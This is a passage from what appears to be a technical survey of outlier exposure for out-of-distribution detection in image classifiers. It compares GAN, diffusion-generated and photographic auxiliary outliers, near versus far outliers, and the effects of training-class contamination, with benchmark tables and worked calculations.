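A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real ones. A good generator produces images that look like the training data, which would make poor outliers. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues therefore trained a GAN together with a classifier so that the generated images fell near the classifier's decision boundaries. They trained the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on these images.

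Hendrycks and colleagues ran Lee's code, then fine-tuned the resulting classifier with OE, using photographs as the auxiliary outliers. The table gives averages over all their test sets, with outliers as the positive class.

| ID dataset | Metric | No outliers | GAN images | GAN images, then photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
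| CIFAR-10 | AUPR | 51.1% | 59.0% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUPR | 27.4% | 33.0% | 44.7% |

GAN images slightly improved AUROC and AUPR, which measure overall ranking, but on CIFAR-10 they raised the false positive rate at the 95% threshold. Photographs then improved every measure much more.

The last column combines both kinds of outlier, so it doesn't show how photographs alone compare with GAN images alone. In the paper's main experiment, a smaller network that never saw GAN images reached an FPR95 of 9.5% on CIFAR-10 after OE. The GAN images therefore seem to have added nothing useful to the photographs.

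This test was harder for the GAN than the one Lee and colleagues ran. They tuned and trained a new network for each kind of test outlier, using samples of that kind. Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings and a single model for all the tests, as an operator would have to do without knowing what outliers to expect. They did not test GAN images on Tiny ImageNet or Places365, because the GANs could not reliably generate such images.

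Results were even less favourable in the later *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which trained with GAN outliers on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 (100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes). Counting ID data as positive, FPR95 rose from 80.2% to 87.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 48.1% to 85.4% on ImageNet-100. Classification accuracy fell by eight to nine points on both. This may be because some generated images looked too much like the known classes, so the training contradicted the correct labels.

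The photographs that outperformed the GAN images were varied as well as real, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two qualities. It therefore does not show that real photographs are always better outliers than GAN images. Lee and colleagues reported that GAN images could be better outliers for CIFAR classifiers than SVHN, which contains real photographs but only of house numbers. Mirzaei and colleagues likewise found that two detectors got notably worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 when SVHN replaced Tiny ImageNet as their auxiliary set.

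### Images from diffusion models

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 5 billion captioned images, lets the user guide this process with text. A text encoder turns the words into a vector, and the model generates an image to match it.

Someone could use such a model to make outliers by asking for a teapot or a bridge, but they would have to think of every outlier in advance. Du and colleagues avoid this with a method called Dream-OOD, which needs only the training images and their class names:

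1. Train an image network so that each training image's vector lies close to the text vector of its class name.
2. Find training images whose vectors lie far from their neighbours, since these are probably at the edge of the known data. Add random noise to each of these vectors several times, and keep the result that lies farthest from the training vectors.
3. Give the new vector to Stable Diffusion in place of the class name's vector, and generate a picture.

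For CIFAR-100, they made 1,000 images per class, 100,000 in total. They trained a classifier with its usual loss and an additional loss that separates known images from outliers by their energy scores. A table in the appendix compares these images with 300K Random Images under the same training settings. It also includes a simpler method, in which Stable Diffusion generated the same number of images from the names of other ImageNet classes. ID data is the positive class.

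| Outliers for CIFAR-100 | Number of outliers | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MSP score) | 0 | 80.15% | 76.45% |
| Diffusion images from other class names | 100,000 | 49.89% | 85.87% |
| Dream-OOD | 100,000 | 40.31% | 90.15% |
| 300K Random Images | 300,000 | 54.32% | 91.34% |

Dream-OOD has the better FPR95 but the photographs have the better AUROC, so a detector trained with the photographs must accept fewer outliers at some thresholds other than the one FPR95 uses. Which set is better therefore depends on how many ID images the operator is willing to reject.

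Dream-OOD's lead in FPR95 may also depend on one test set, iSUN. It accepted only 1.1% of the iSUN scenes but 70.9% of the Places365 scenes, and without iSUN its mean FPR95 would be 50.1%. Du and colleagues give only the average for 300K Random Images, so readers can't check whether iSUN accounts for most of the difference.

How the outliers are generated matters a good deal. Dream-OOD's FPR95 was almost ten points lower than that of the images made from other class names. But the list of names probably included some CIFAR-100 classes if it was the same as in the paper's ImageNet experiment. Du and colleagues also tried mixing the text vectors of two known classes, but the resulting images often still showed one of those classes.

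Auxiliary outliers may not need to be images. Du and colleagues argue that images carry fine detail that outliers in feature space lack, and Dream-OOD, which generates images, beat an earlier feature-space method, NPOS, which had an FPR95 of 46.7% on CIFAR-100. But Jung and colleagues report an FPR95 of 38.1% for ARES, which also makes its outliers in feature space, and 42.4% for Dream-OOD. ARES trained for 500 epochs and most of the methods it was compared with trained for 100, so longer training may explain its lead. On CIFAR-10, ARES had an FPR95 of 8.6%, compared with 9.0% for Dream-OOD, but this rose to 13.5% when ARES trained for only 100 epochs.

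Some later methods start from more than class names. *FodFoM* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses one model to write a caption for each training image and another to turn the caption into a text vector. It pushes the vectors at the edge of each class further outwards and uses Stable Diffusion to generate images from them. It also makes a second kind of outlier by blurring the main object in a training photograph, which leaves mostly background. Training a classifier to treat these images as outliers should teach it to rely on the object, so that, for example, it does not recognise a boat merely because the picture shows water.

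### RODEO's comparison of outlier sources

Mirzaei and colleagues compared seven sources of outliers with the same detector, the broadest test of realism here. They used one-versus-rest anomaly detection and adversarial training. Adversarial training adds tiny changes to the training images, chosen to fool the network, to make it resist such changes. This usually lowers scores on unaltered images.

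The method generates its own outliers with a diffusion model, starting from a real training image. It first finds words close in meaning to the normal class but distinct from it, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds descriptions of damage, such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to a picture of a screw, stopping well short of pure noise, and removes the noise while steering the picture towards one of the new descriptions, which keeps much of the original's style. A filter based on CLIP discards any picture that still matches the normal class too well.

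The table gives AUROC for the main sources. The means cover six datasets, two of which are not shown in the table (a set of factory defects and Fashion-MNIST). The last column gives the mean when an attacker alters the test images.

| Outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Head CT scans | Covid-19 scans | Mean | Mean under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4% | 60.1% | 59.0% | 40.7% | 54.8% | 7.1% |
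| GAN images | 67.4% | 80.3% | 71.5% | 39.6% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| Dream-OOD | 58.2% | 80.5% | 69.9% | 44.1% | 62.4% | 22.7% |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3% | 90.0% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 76.6% | 36.5% |
| RODEO | 87.4% | 99.4% | 87.3% | 79.6% | 85.1% | 65.6% |

On CIFAR-10, photographs and RODEO's images perform equally well, and both beat the other sources by about 20 points or more. RODEO's advantage over photographs comes mainly from digits and scans. A detector can tell a colour photograph from a CT scan by style alone, so it learns little from the photograph about what an abnormal scan looks like. An outlier made from a real scan removes most of that shortcut. On factory defects, however, photographs did slightly better than RODEO (64.6% against 61.5%).

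Dream-OOD did much worse here than in its developers' tests. Mirzaei and colleagues think its images often had a different style from the training data, because Stable Diffusion tends to reproduce the styles it learned from the web. The change of task may matter too, since Dream-OOD's developers tested it with a hundred known classes and no adversarial training, while this detector had one known class. Developers also usually know best how to tune their own method, which would favour each team's own images.

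Mirzaei and colleagues explain their results with a measure that rewards outliers for being varied and close to the ID data:

FDC = log(1 + 10,000 × density × coverage / FID)

FDC combines FID, a distance between two sets of images, with density and coverage, which together are meant to measure variety. RODEO's images have the highest FDC on every dataset, but FDC does not predict the other results well. On CIFAR-10, photographs blended with training images have a slightly higher FDC than plain photographs (3.34 against 3.21), yet the detector's AUROC was 59.4% with the blends and 87.3% with the plain photographs. On MNIST, Dream-OOD's images have a much higher FDC than photographs but gave a lower AUROC. FDC is therefore not a reliable way to choose an auxiliary set without training a detector.

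### Whether outliers need to be real photographs

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that "real and diverse data is enough", in reply to the view that outliers had to be synthetic or carefully chosen to lie near the training data. Later results largely support this for classifiers of everyday objects. Generated images can also work; those from Dream-OOD halved FPR95 on CIFAR-100.

The comparison on CIFAR-100 probably understates how well photographs work as outliers, because 300K Random Images is not the strongest set available. When Jiang and colleagues switched to ImageNet-RC, FPR95 for plain OE fell by 37 points. Their tests differed from those of Du and colleagues, but this gap between two sets of photographs is much larger than Dream-OOD's 14-point lead. Someone training a classifier of everyday objects has little reason to generate outliers if they can use a collection like ImageNet.

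Generated outliers make more sense for scans and other specialised images, where everyday photographs differ too obviously from the ID data. Someone who knows the field still needs to check them. RODEO uses ImageNet to set the threshold for its CLIP filter, and a threshold that works for photographs of objects may not separate normal scans from abnormal ones.

Generating outliers also takes time. On ImageNet-100, Du and colleagues spent about 27 hours training the image network, generating 100,000 pictures and training the final classifier, while training an ordinary classifier took about 8 hours. The resulting FPR95 was 38.8%, compared with 41.2% for ReAct, which needs no outliers and instead limits unusually large values inside an ordinary classifier.

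## Outliers near to or far from the training classes

The best distance for auxiliary outliers depends on which inputs the detector needs to reject. Ordinary photographs help a classifier of bird species reject cars, but not new species of bird. Outliers that resemble the training classes can help with both, but they also make it harder to avoid rejecting ID data, and giving them more weight can slightly weaken noise detection.

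### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a detector reduces every input to one number, x. For ID data, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). One developer trains the detector with far outliers from N(10, 1), and another uses near outliers from N(3, 1). Both give outliers and ID data equal weight. In each case, the best boundary lies halfway between the ID mean and the outlier mean, and the detector flags everything above it.

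| Training outliers | Boundary | Misses among outliers from N(4, 1) | ID data rejected | Misses among outliers from N(−4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(10, 1) | 5 | 84% | Under 0.0001% | Nearly 100% |
| N(3, 1) | 1.5 | 0.6% | 6.7% | Nearly 100% |

The near outliers produce a much tighter boundary, which catches almost all the test outliers around 4. It also causes false alarms, because the near outliers overlap with ID data. Halving the weight of the near outliers moves the boundary to 1.73, where the detector rejects 4.2% of ID data and misses 1.2% of the outliers around 4.

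Neither detector detects outliers around −4, although these are closer to the ID data than the far training outliers. As in Mirzaei and colleagues' example, training outliers at the right distance are not enough if they all lie in one direction.

A tighter boundary alone can't improve the usual metrics, AUROC and FPR95. In the example, if an operator sets the threshold to accept 95% of ID data, the threshold is 1.64 whichever outliers the developer used, and both detectors miss 0.9% of the outliers around 4. Their AUROC is also identical, because both outlier scores rise with x. Near outliers can improve these metrics only by changing which features the detector relies on.

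A second feature makes this possible. Suppose the detector measures colour and shape, each with a standard deviation of 1. The far outliers differ from ID data by 10 in colour and 3 in shape, and the near ones differ by 3 in shape only. The best score is then 10 × colour + 3 × shape for the far outliers, and shape alone for the near ones. This gives the following AUROC on two kinds of test outlier:

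| Training outliers differ in | Test outliers that differ by 4 in shape | Test outliers that differ by 10 in colour |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 79.2% | Nearly 100% |
| Shape only | 99.8% | 50.0% |

A detector trained with far outliers can rely on colour, the easier cue, so it does worse on outliers with familiar colours. A detector trained with near outliers has to use shape, but then it does not use colour at all. Real networks use many more features, but the experiments show signs of both effects.

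### House numbers, CIFAR-10 and generated near outliers

*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares three outlier sets for CIFAR-100 classifiers: house numbers from SVHN, the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, and images that a GAN generates to be near outliers. It defines near outliers as images that look like the ID data but belong to none of its classes. To produce them, the researchers penalise the generator for images that look different from the training images and reward it for images on which several trained classifiers disagree. They measure disagreement as

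disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. If one classifier is certain that an image shows a cat and another is certain that it shows a dog, the average prediction is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Each separate prediction has an entropy of zero, so the disagreement is 0.69. If both classifiers are evenly split between cat and dog, the disagreement is zero. For CIFAR-100, the researchers keep images that score between 0.4 and 0.8, which removes images that probably show a known class and images that are too strange.

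Near outliers generated for ImageNet look odd to a person, with patches of real objects in the wrong order. They were still the best outliers of the three sets. The table gives AUROC for two networks, a ResNet-50 and a Wide-ResNet-28-10.

| Outliers | ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet test | ResNet-50, SVHN test | Wide-ResNet, Tiny ImageNet test | Wide-ResNet, SVHN test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% | 81.5% |
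| SVHN | 80.0% | – | 82.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 84.5% |
| Generated near outliers | 84.4% | 87.0% | 85.6% | 87.2% |

On the independent Tiny ImageNet test, training with the generated images as outliers improved detection by about four to five points, while training with the house numbers (SVHN) improved it by one point or less. CIFAR-10 came in between, although with the Wide-ResNet it beat SVHN by only 0.2 points, too little to rank the two. Classification accuracy fell by less than one point in every case.

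Training on the generated images also gave the best results on house numbers, which are far from the CIFAR-100 classes. The two-feature example would lead us to expect near outliers to do poorly there, so the generated images probably varied enough in appearance for the network to learn more than one cue.

Distance may not fully explain the ranking. SVHN contains only digits and CIFAR-10 has ten classes, while the generated images draw on all hundred classes of CIFAR-100, so the nearest set was probably also the most varied. A cleaner test would compare near and far sets with the same number of classes.

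Training with the ordinary datasets did little to improve detection of the nearest outliers, the generated images. On these images, the ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 56.4% without outlier training, 60.5% after training with SVHN and 62.6% after training with CIFAR-10.

Outliers that resemble the training data only in their pixels may not help a detector recognise new classes. In *A Continual Learning Framework for Adaptive Defect Classification and Inspection*, Sun, Al Kontar and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on handwritten zeros and ones and compared two outlier sets: images with adversarial changes to their pixels, and images of eights and nines. With the adversarial images, the detector failed to recognise twos and threes as new. The network could separate the adversarial images from ID data more easily than it could separate real new digits, so training on them helped little. With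 eights and nines, the detector detected between 80% and 87% of the digits from two to seven, at a threshold set to flag 80% of the training outliers.

Sun and colleagues advise developers to hold out one known class and use it as the outliers. This is an easy way to get near outliers with exactly the right style, but the detector learns to flag a class the developer already knows about.

### New species and new models of car

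A classifier of bird species will probably be given images of bird species it wasn't trained on, and training with ordinary auxiliary sets works worst on these outliers. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Mixture Outlier Exposure* with four datasets, one each of aircraft, cars, butterflies and North American birds. In each dataset, they trained on 90 to 200 classes and held out another 12 to 55 as fine-grained test outliers. Images from the other three datasets served as coarse test outliers. They repeated every experiment with three random choices of held-out classes.

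This design avoids an ambiguity about near outliers. If a classifier has the class "cat", it is debatable whether it should flag a leopard as an outlier or label it a cat. But a classifier that separates hundreds of bird species clearly shouldn't label a new species as one it was trained on.

The auxiliary outliers came from WebVision, a collection of web photographs found by searching for ImageNet's thousand class names. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the share of test outliers that the detector rejected while accepting 95% of ID images. This equals 100% minus FPR95, with ID data as the positive class. MixOE is the researchers' own method, described below.

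| ID data | Coarse, no outliers | Coarse, OE | Coarse, MixOE | Fine, no outliers | Fine, OE | Fine, MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 71.2% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 21.4% | 20.1% | 29.5% |
| Cars | 87.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 56.1% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| Butterflies | 88.5% | 93.4% | 93.9% | 32.8% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Birds | 68.7% | 98.0% | 91.9% | 22.4% | 21.4% | 26.7% |

Plain OE scored almost perfectly on the coarse tests for three of the four datasets. On the fine-grained tests, it did slightly worse than training without outliers on every dataset.

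To find out why, Zhang and colleagues plotted the features of a network trained without outliers in two dimensions. The coarse test outliers formed a fairly compact group, which the auxiliary outliers surrounded. The fine-grained test outliers spread over a much wider area, and many were near or inside the ID clusters, where there were few auxiliary outliers. OE therefore did little to control the network's confidence there. A two-dimensional plot can hide separations in the full feature space, but the scores in the table support the same explanation.

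Before training, the researchers removed 491,000 photographs related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds, so that the outliers would contain no information about the tests. This made the test fair but also removed most of the natural near outliers. The experiment therefore shows that distant photographs don't help detect new species, but leaves open whether photographs of other birds would.

MixOE makes near outliers by blending an ID image with an auxiliary one:

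mixed image = λ · ID image + (1 − λ) · outlier

target = λ · correct label + (1 − λ) · uniform distribution

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If a mixed image is 60% sparrow and the classifier knows 200 species, the target probability is 60.2% for the sparrow's species and 0.2% for each of the others. Confidence should then fall gradually as an image becomes less like the known birds. A second version, used for the table, pastes a piece of one image into the other instead of blending them.

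On the fine-grained tests, MixOE caught 4 to 13 percentage points more of the outliers than the detector trained without outliers. It also raised classification accuracy by 1.1 points on average, while OE lowered it by 0.3. Mixing ID images only with each other produced smaller gains on fine-grained tests and rarely any on coarse ones, so the auxiliary photographs helped. But even with MixOE, the detector accepted nearly three quarters of the images of new bird species.

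MixOE has not transferred well to the standard benchmarks. Wan and colleagues tested it on the *OpenOOD v1.5* near sets and found an FPR95 of 51.5% for CIFAR-10, compared with 19.8% for plain OE and 48.2% without outliers. It also did worse than plain OE on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. In that benchmark, the auxiliary classes are ordinary objects, much like the near test classes, so unmixed outliers may already cover the region where the near test classes lie. Mixing them with ID images could then weaken a useful signal. MixOE seems most useful when the auxiliary set has no near outliers.

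### When distant outliers are enough

Some detectors do well when trained with outliers that look nothing like their ID data. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with web photographs as outliers, its FPR95 (with outliers as the positive class) fell on all nine test sets. It fell from 11.4% to 0.3% on icons and emojis, which look like neither house numbers nor photographs. It fell from 6.4% to 0.1% on Chars74K, a set of photographed characters, after the researchers removed digits and letters that look like digits from the set. In an early experiment on handwritten digits, the same photographs raised AUPR from 94.2% to 97.0%.

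The letters' success is surprising because they resemble house numbers far more than web photographs do. But house numbers are an easy case. The classifier detected outliers well even before OE, so most test outliers were already well separated from the digits.

The same paper found that closeness could matter for harder ID data. In its text experiments, processing the outliers to look more like the ID text significantly improved detection. Without this step, a network may learn little more than a superficial cue that separates the two sets, just as the detector in the two-feature example relied on colour.

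Hendrycks and colleagues also tried online hard example mining, which gives more weight to difficult outliers. This improved detection of the hardest anomalies, but the classifier became slightly worse at detecting noise and other images without realistic local detail. The paper gives no scores, so we can't tell how large either effect was. Both effects make sense, because a network that trains less on crude outliers has fewer chances to learn crude cues. Anyone who selects only near or difficult outliers should therefore keep a noise test in the evaluation.

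### A Gaussian model of informative outliers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, explain mathematically why outliers near the boundary might be more useful than others. They model ID data as a Gaussian in d dimensions, with centre μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. When d is large, nearly all the points lie about σ√d from the centre. With σ = 1 and d = 10,000, almost all of them are between 98 and 102 from it.

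The detector is a ball that accepts every point within a distance r of its own centre, u. Test outliers can follow any distribution, as long as almost none of them lie closer to μ than

τ = σ√d + σγ + ε√d

The number γ sets the width of the gap between ID data and outliers, and ε is the largest change an attacker can make to each coordinate of an input.

The hard part is centring the ball, because an off-centre ball leaves out ID data on one side and lets in outliers on the other. Finding μ accurately enough from ID data alone takes on the order of d/γ² examples. Outliers that surround the cloud just beyond its edge cut this to about d/γ⁴, because a misplaced ball will contain some of them. For d = 10,000 and γ = √10, the number of ID examples needed falls from about 1,000 to about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

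Real auxiliary sets are messier, so the model also includes a mixed collection. A small share ν of it surrounds the ID data, an equal share is hidden ID data, and the rest is very far away. The distant points lie outside both good and bad balls, so they can't help distinguish between them. The hidden ID data are harmful because they count against a ball that correctly contains them.

Chen and colleagues first estimate a rough centre from the ID data and keep only the auxiliary points whose distance from it falls within a chosen range. They then shift the centre so that as few of these points as possible are inside the ball. They prove that, with enough data, the detector rejects at most exp(−cγ²) of ID data for some constant c. The share of test outliers it accepts is no larger than the small share that the model allows inside the distance τ.

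The proof needs strong assumptions. The informative outliers must surround the ID data in every direction and lie within a certain range of distances, and the attacker's changes must be small. The number of auxiliary points must be at least

exp(Cγ⁴) / (ν²η²) · log(dσ/α)

where C is a large constant, η measures how evenly the informative outliers surround the ID data, and α is the accepted chance of failure. If the informative share drops tenfold, the requirement rises a hundredfold. In the example above, γ⁴ is 100, so even with C = 1 the exponential factor exceeds 10⁴³. The theorem is a proof of principle and can't tell anyone how many outliers to collect. If the informative outliers surround the ID data perfectly evenly, a simpler procedure needs about d/(ν²γ²) auxiliary points, which is 400,000 in the example when ν is 5%.

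Chen and colleagues ran a more practical test. Before each epoch, they drew 400,000 random outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, ranked them by how strongly the current network classified them as ID data, and trained on 100,000 from a chosen part of the ranking. They gave the network an extra output class for outliers and used adversarial training. The table gives the mean FPR95 on unaltered test outliers, with ID data as the positive class.

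| Outliers used for training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest quarter | 0.07% | 2.24% | 44.38% |
| A quarter, after skipping the hardest eighth | 1.30% | 1.69% | 26.91% |
| Second-hardest quarter | 1.36% | 2.34% | 32.43% |
| Third-hardest quarter | 2.11% | 4.03% | 32.30% |
| Easiest quarter | 2.91% | 5.35% | 38.56% |

For house numbers, harder outliers always worked better. For the CIFAR datasets, skipping the very hardest outliers worked best, which the researchers attribute to near-duplicates of training images in the outlier collection. When they switched to ImageNet-RC, which has far fewer near-duplicates, the hardest outliers worked best for all three datasets. The Gaussian model predicts this pattern, since it also discards points that are very close to the ID data or very far from it.

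On CIFAR-100, however, random outliers gave an FPR95 of 51.5% under the same kind of training, worse than every row of the table, including the easiest quarter. Difficulty can't explain why both the hardest and the easiest outliers beat a random mixture of all of them. Variation between runs may partly explain this.

"Hard" also has a narrower meaning here than "semantically near", because the ranking uses the network's own score. A strange texture could rank above a related animal if the network gave it a misleading score. Most of the CIFAR test sets contained scenes, textures or house numbers, and none contained pure noise. The improvement therefore shows that hard outliers can help with far tests, but it does not contradict the weakness on noise that Hendrycks and colleagues saw.

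### Whether near outliers need a different target

Wan and colleagues argue that OE's uniform target suits some outliers better than others. A school bus has much more in common with a truck than with a cat, but the uniform target trains the network to ignore this, an effect they call over-softening.

Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks gives a school bus logits of 0, 0 and 3, and so a 91% probability of being a truck. OE's target is 33% for each class. AOE instead divides the logits by a temperature T, applies the softmax, and uses the result as the target. At T = 2, the target is 69% for "truck" and 15% each for "cat" and "dog". The slope of the loss with respect to the "truck" logit is 0.22, compared with 0.58 under OE, so training pushes the bus away from "truck" less than half as hard.

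The method learns T during training. Another loss term pushes the softened target towards uniform, so the network still becomes less confident about outliers overall. In the experiments, T settled between 1.5 and 2 and then drifted downwards.

Wan and colleagues support the idea with a theorem that sets an upper limit on the average gap between the confidence of ID data and that of outliers. They conclude from it that flattening outlier predictions too much narrows the gap, but the formula points the other way. Let m be the average lead of an outlier's top logit over the next one, and v² the variance of that lead. Apart from a remainder term, the outliers lower the limit by

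g + ½ · g · (1 − g) · v², where g = 1 / (1 + (k − 1) · exp(−m))

With ten classes and v² = 1, this comes to 0.321 when m is 1 and 0.145 when m is 0. Complete flattening therefore gives the higher limit, if nothing else changes. Uniform targets could still hurt by disturbing the features of real trucks, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

The experiments are better evidence. The table gives FPR95 on the near and far tests of *OpenOOD v1.5*, with ID data as the positive class. For these results, AOE's temperature was trained jointly with the network.

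| ID data | Near, no outliers | Near, OE | Near, AOE | Far, no outliers | Far, OE | Far, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.2% | 19.8% | 17.4% | 31.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.8% | 30.7% | 30.1% | 58.7% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | 54.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% | 35.4% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

AOE improved on OE in every column, usually by about two points. The only large gain was on the far tests for CIFAR-100, although an argument about school buses and trucks would lead us to expect it on the near tests. That gain shrank from 8.7 points to 1.3 when a WideResNet replaced the ResNet-18.

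Part of the gain also does not depend on semantic relations. Giving CIFAR-100's outliers random soft targets lowered FPR95 on the far tests from 54.8% to 50.2%, about half of AOE's improvement. Avoiding the uniform target seems to help somewhat, and preserving the outliers' resemblance to known classes may account for the rest.

If all the outliers are far from the training classes, AOE has little resemblance to preserve. For an image of an apron, a CIFAR-10 classifier's softened prediction was already nearly even across the ten classes, so AOE's target was almost the same as OE's. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. There is little reason to expect much from AOE when the auxiliary set contains only unrelated images. Someone with many near outliers could try it with almost no extra computation.

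### Choosing by the outliers expected in use

For near test outliers, the auxiliary set should contain classes of the same general kind. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments on large photographs, two classifiers used the same auxiliary collection, ImageNet-22K, which consists mostly of objects. The scene classifier, trained on Places365, gained nothing on 69 new kinds of scene, with an FPR95 of 87.3% before OE and 87.5% after, counting outliers as the positive class. The object classifier, trained on Tiny ImageNet, improved from 67.3% to 11.6% on 800 new classes of object. Differences in how the researchers cropped and resized the images could explain some of that improvement, but probably not all of it.

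A developer who can't find related classes could hold out a known class or blend outliers with ID images. Either way, the developer should check how many ID images the detector rejects at the threshold it will use in deployment, since AUROC and FPR95 don't show whether the boundary is too tight. The developer also has to decide which neighbouring classes count as outliers, as with the leopard and the cat.

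Training on a varied set of ordinary photographs is usually enough for detecting far test outliers. This training did not help the scene classifier detect new scenes, but it lowered the classifier's FPR95 from 59.1% to 0.0% on icons and from 19.9% to 0.0% on house numbers. Near outliers can also improve far detection, as the generated images did for CIFAR-100, but they are harder to obtain.

Most systems will receive both near and far outliers, so a sensible first choice of auxiliary data is a broad set of photographs with some near outliers added, rather than near outliers alone. None of these experiments varied the proportion of near to far outliers while keeping the total number and variety fixed, so developers will have to find the right mixture by testing on both kinds.

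## Training-class images hidden in the auxiliary set

An auxiliary set rich in near outliers will often also contain images of the training classes. OE then trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on images it should recognise. The contamination rate, c, is the share of the auxiliary set that belongs to the ID classes. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a rate of 10% did almost no harm and a rate of 95% cancelled most of OE's benefit. The hidden images in those experiments came evenly from all ten classes. A simple calculation suggests that the same number of hidden images from a single class would harm that class much more.

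### How the images get in

Large collections rarely use the same class names as the ID data. Tiny ImageNet, for example, has no class called "dog", but it has six breeds of dog. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, searched the datasets that CIFAR researchers use as outliers and counted the images that show a CIFAR class. They first picked out whole classes, such as the dog breeds, then looked through the remaining images and found more, including a dog sitting in a bucket. The table gives the share of each test set that belongs to the ID classes.

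| Dataset | Images of CIFAR-10 classes | Images of CIFAR-100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.1% | 25.0% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.02% | 24.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 3.6% | 7.5% |

The same auxiliary set can contain few training-class images for one classifier and many for another. LSUN has almost none of CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, but objects from CIFAR-100 classes such as "bed" and "bridge" are common in its scenes.

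The rate in 80 Million Tiny Images is much lower. Augustin and Hein (2020), in *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting*, estimate that it has roughly 100 times as many unrelated images as images from CIFAR-10's classes, so c is about 1%, which is still some 800,000 images. Hendrycks and colleagues left most of them in, because their filter was meant to keep the auxiliary and test data apart. Overlap with the test outliers is a different problem, because it makes a detector look better than it is.

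Selecting difficult outliers, as Chen and colleagues do, raises the contamination rate. If 1% of a collection is hidden ID data and all of it falls in the quarter that the classifier scores as most similar to ID data, that quarter is 4% ID data.

### What an ideal classifier would predict

Consider a kind of image that occurs in the ID data but never among true outliers, such as a clear photograph of a cat. If the contamination matches the ID data, this kind of image is c times as common in the auxiliary set as in the labelled data. With K classes, an image x with label y then contributes on average

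−log f_y(x) − (λc/K) · [ log f_1(x) + … + log f_K(x) ]

to the OE objective. To minimise this, the classifier has to make each probability proportional to the total weight on its logarithm. The weight is 1 + λc/K for the correct class and λc/K for each of the others, and the weights add up to 1 + λc. The best prediction for the correct class is therefore

f_y(x) = (1 + λc/K) / (1 + λc)

With λ = 0.5 and ten classes, this is 0.96 when c is 0.1 and 0.71 when c is 0.95. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove a more general version of this result, and Augustin and Hein prove one for auxiliary sets that contain the ID classes.

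The correct class keeps the highest probability however large c is, so an ideal classifier would lose no accuracy. It might not get worse at detection either, because Bitterwolf and colleagues show that AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. If the score of every ID image falls from 1.00 to 0.71 and the score of every outlier stays at 0.10, the order does not change.

Contamination does harm detection of borderline images. Take a kind of image that is ten times as common among true outliers as in the ID data, but that always has the label "cat" when it does occur in the ID data. The same derivation gives these probabilities for "cat":

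| Contamination rate | Clear cat | Borderline image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 |

The gap hardly changes at first and then closes quickly. A real network's scores vary for many other reasons, and that variation can easily hide a gap of 0.09.

So far the hidden images have come evenly from all the classes. Now suppose they all belong to one of ten equal classes, say "dog". Dogs make up a tenth of the labelled data, so the ratio of hidden to labelled dogs is ten times what it was, and c becomes cK in the formula for that class. With 10% contamination, the ideal probability is 0.70 for a dog and 1.00 for the other nine classes.

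This could hurt detection substantially. Dogs are 10% of the ID data, so an operator who wants to accept 95% of ID images has to accept at least half of the dogs. That requires lowering the threshold to about 0.70, and the detector will then accept any outlier that scores above it. With a hundred classes, a single class's score would fall to 0.67 if its images made up only 1% of the auxiliary set.

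Such concentration is realistic because nearly 120 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K are dog breeds. Using the full dataset as outliers for CIFAR-10 would lower the ideal probability for dogs to about 0.66. But the measured effect may be milder, since *The Best of Both Worlds* found better detection with a shrunken ImageNet-1K than with TIN-597. The hidden dog images may be one reason ImageNet-1K reduced accuracy on noisy images more than TIN-597 did.

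All these figures describe an ideal classifier with unlimited data. A real network uses the same features for several classes, so training it to be less confident on dogs could also make it less confident on cats. It could also memorise individual images and give quite different predictions for a labelled dog image and one hidden in the auxiliary set.

### Measured effects on detection

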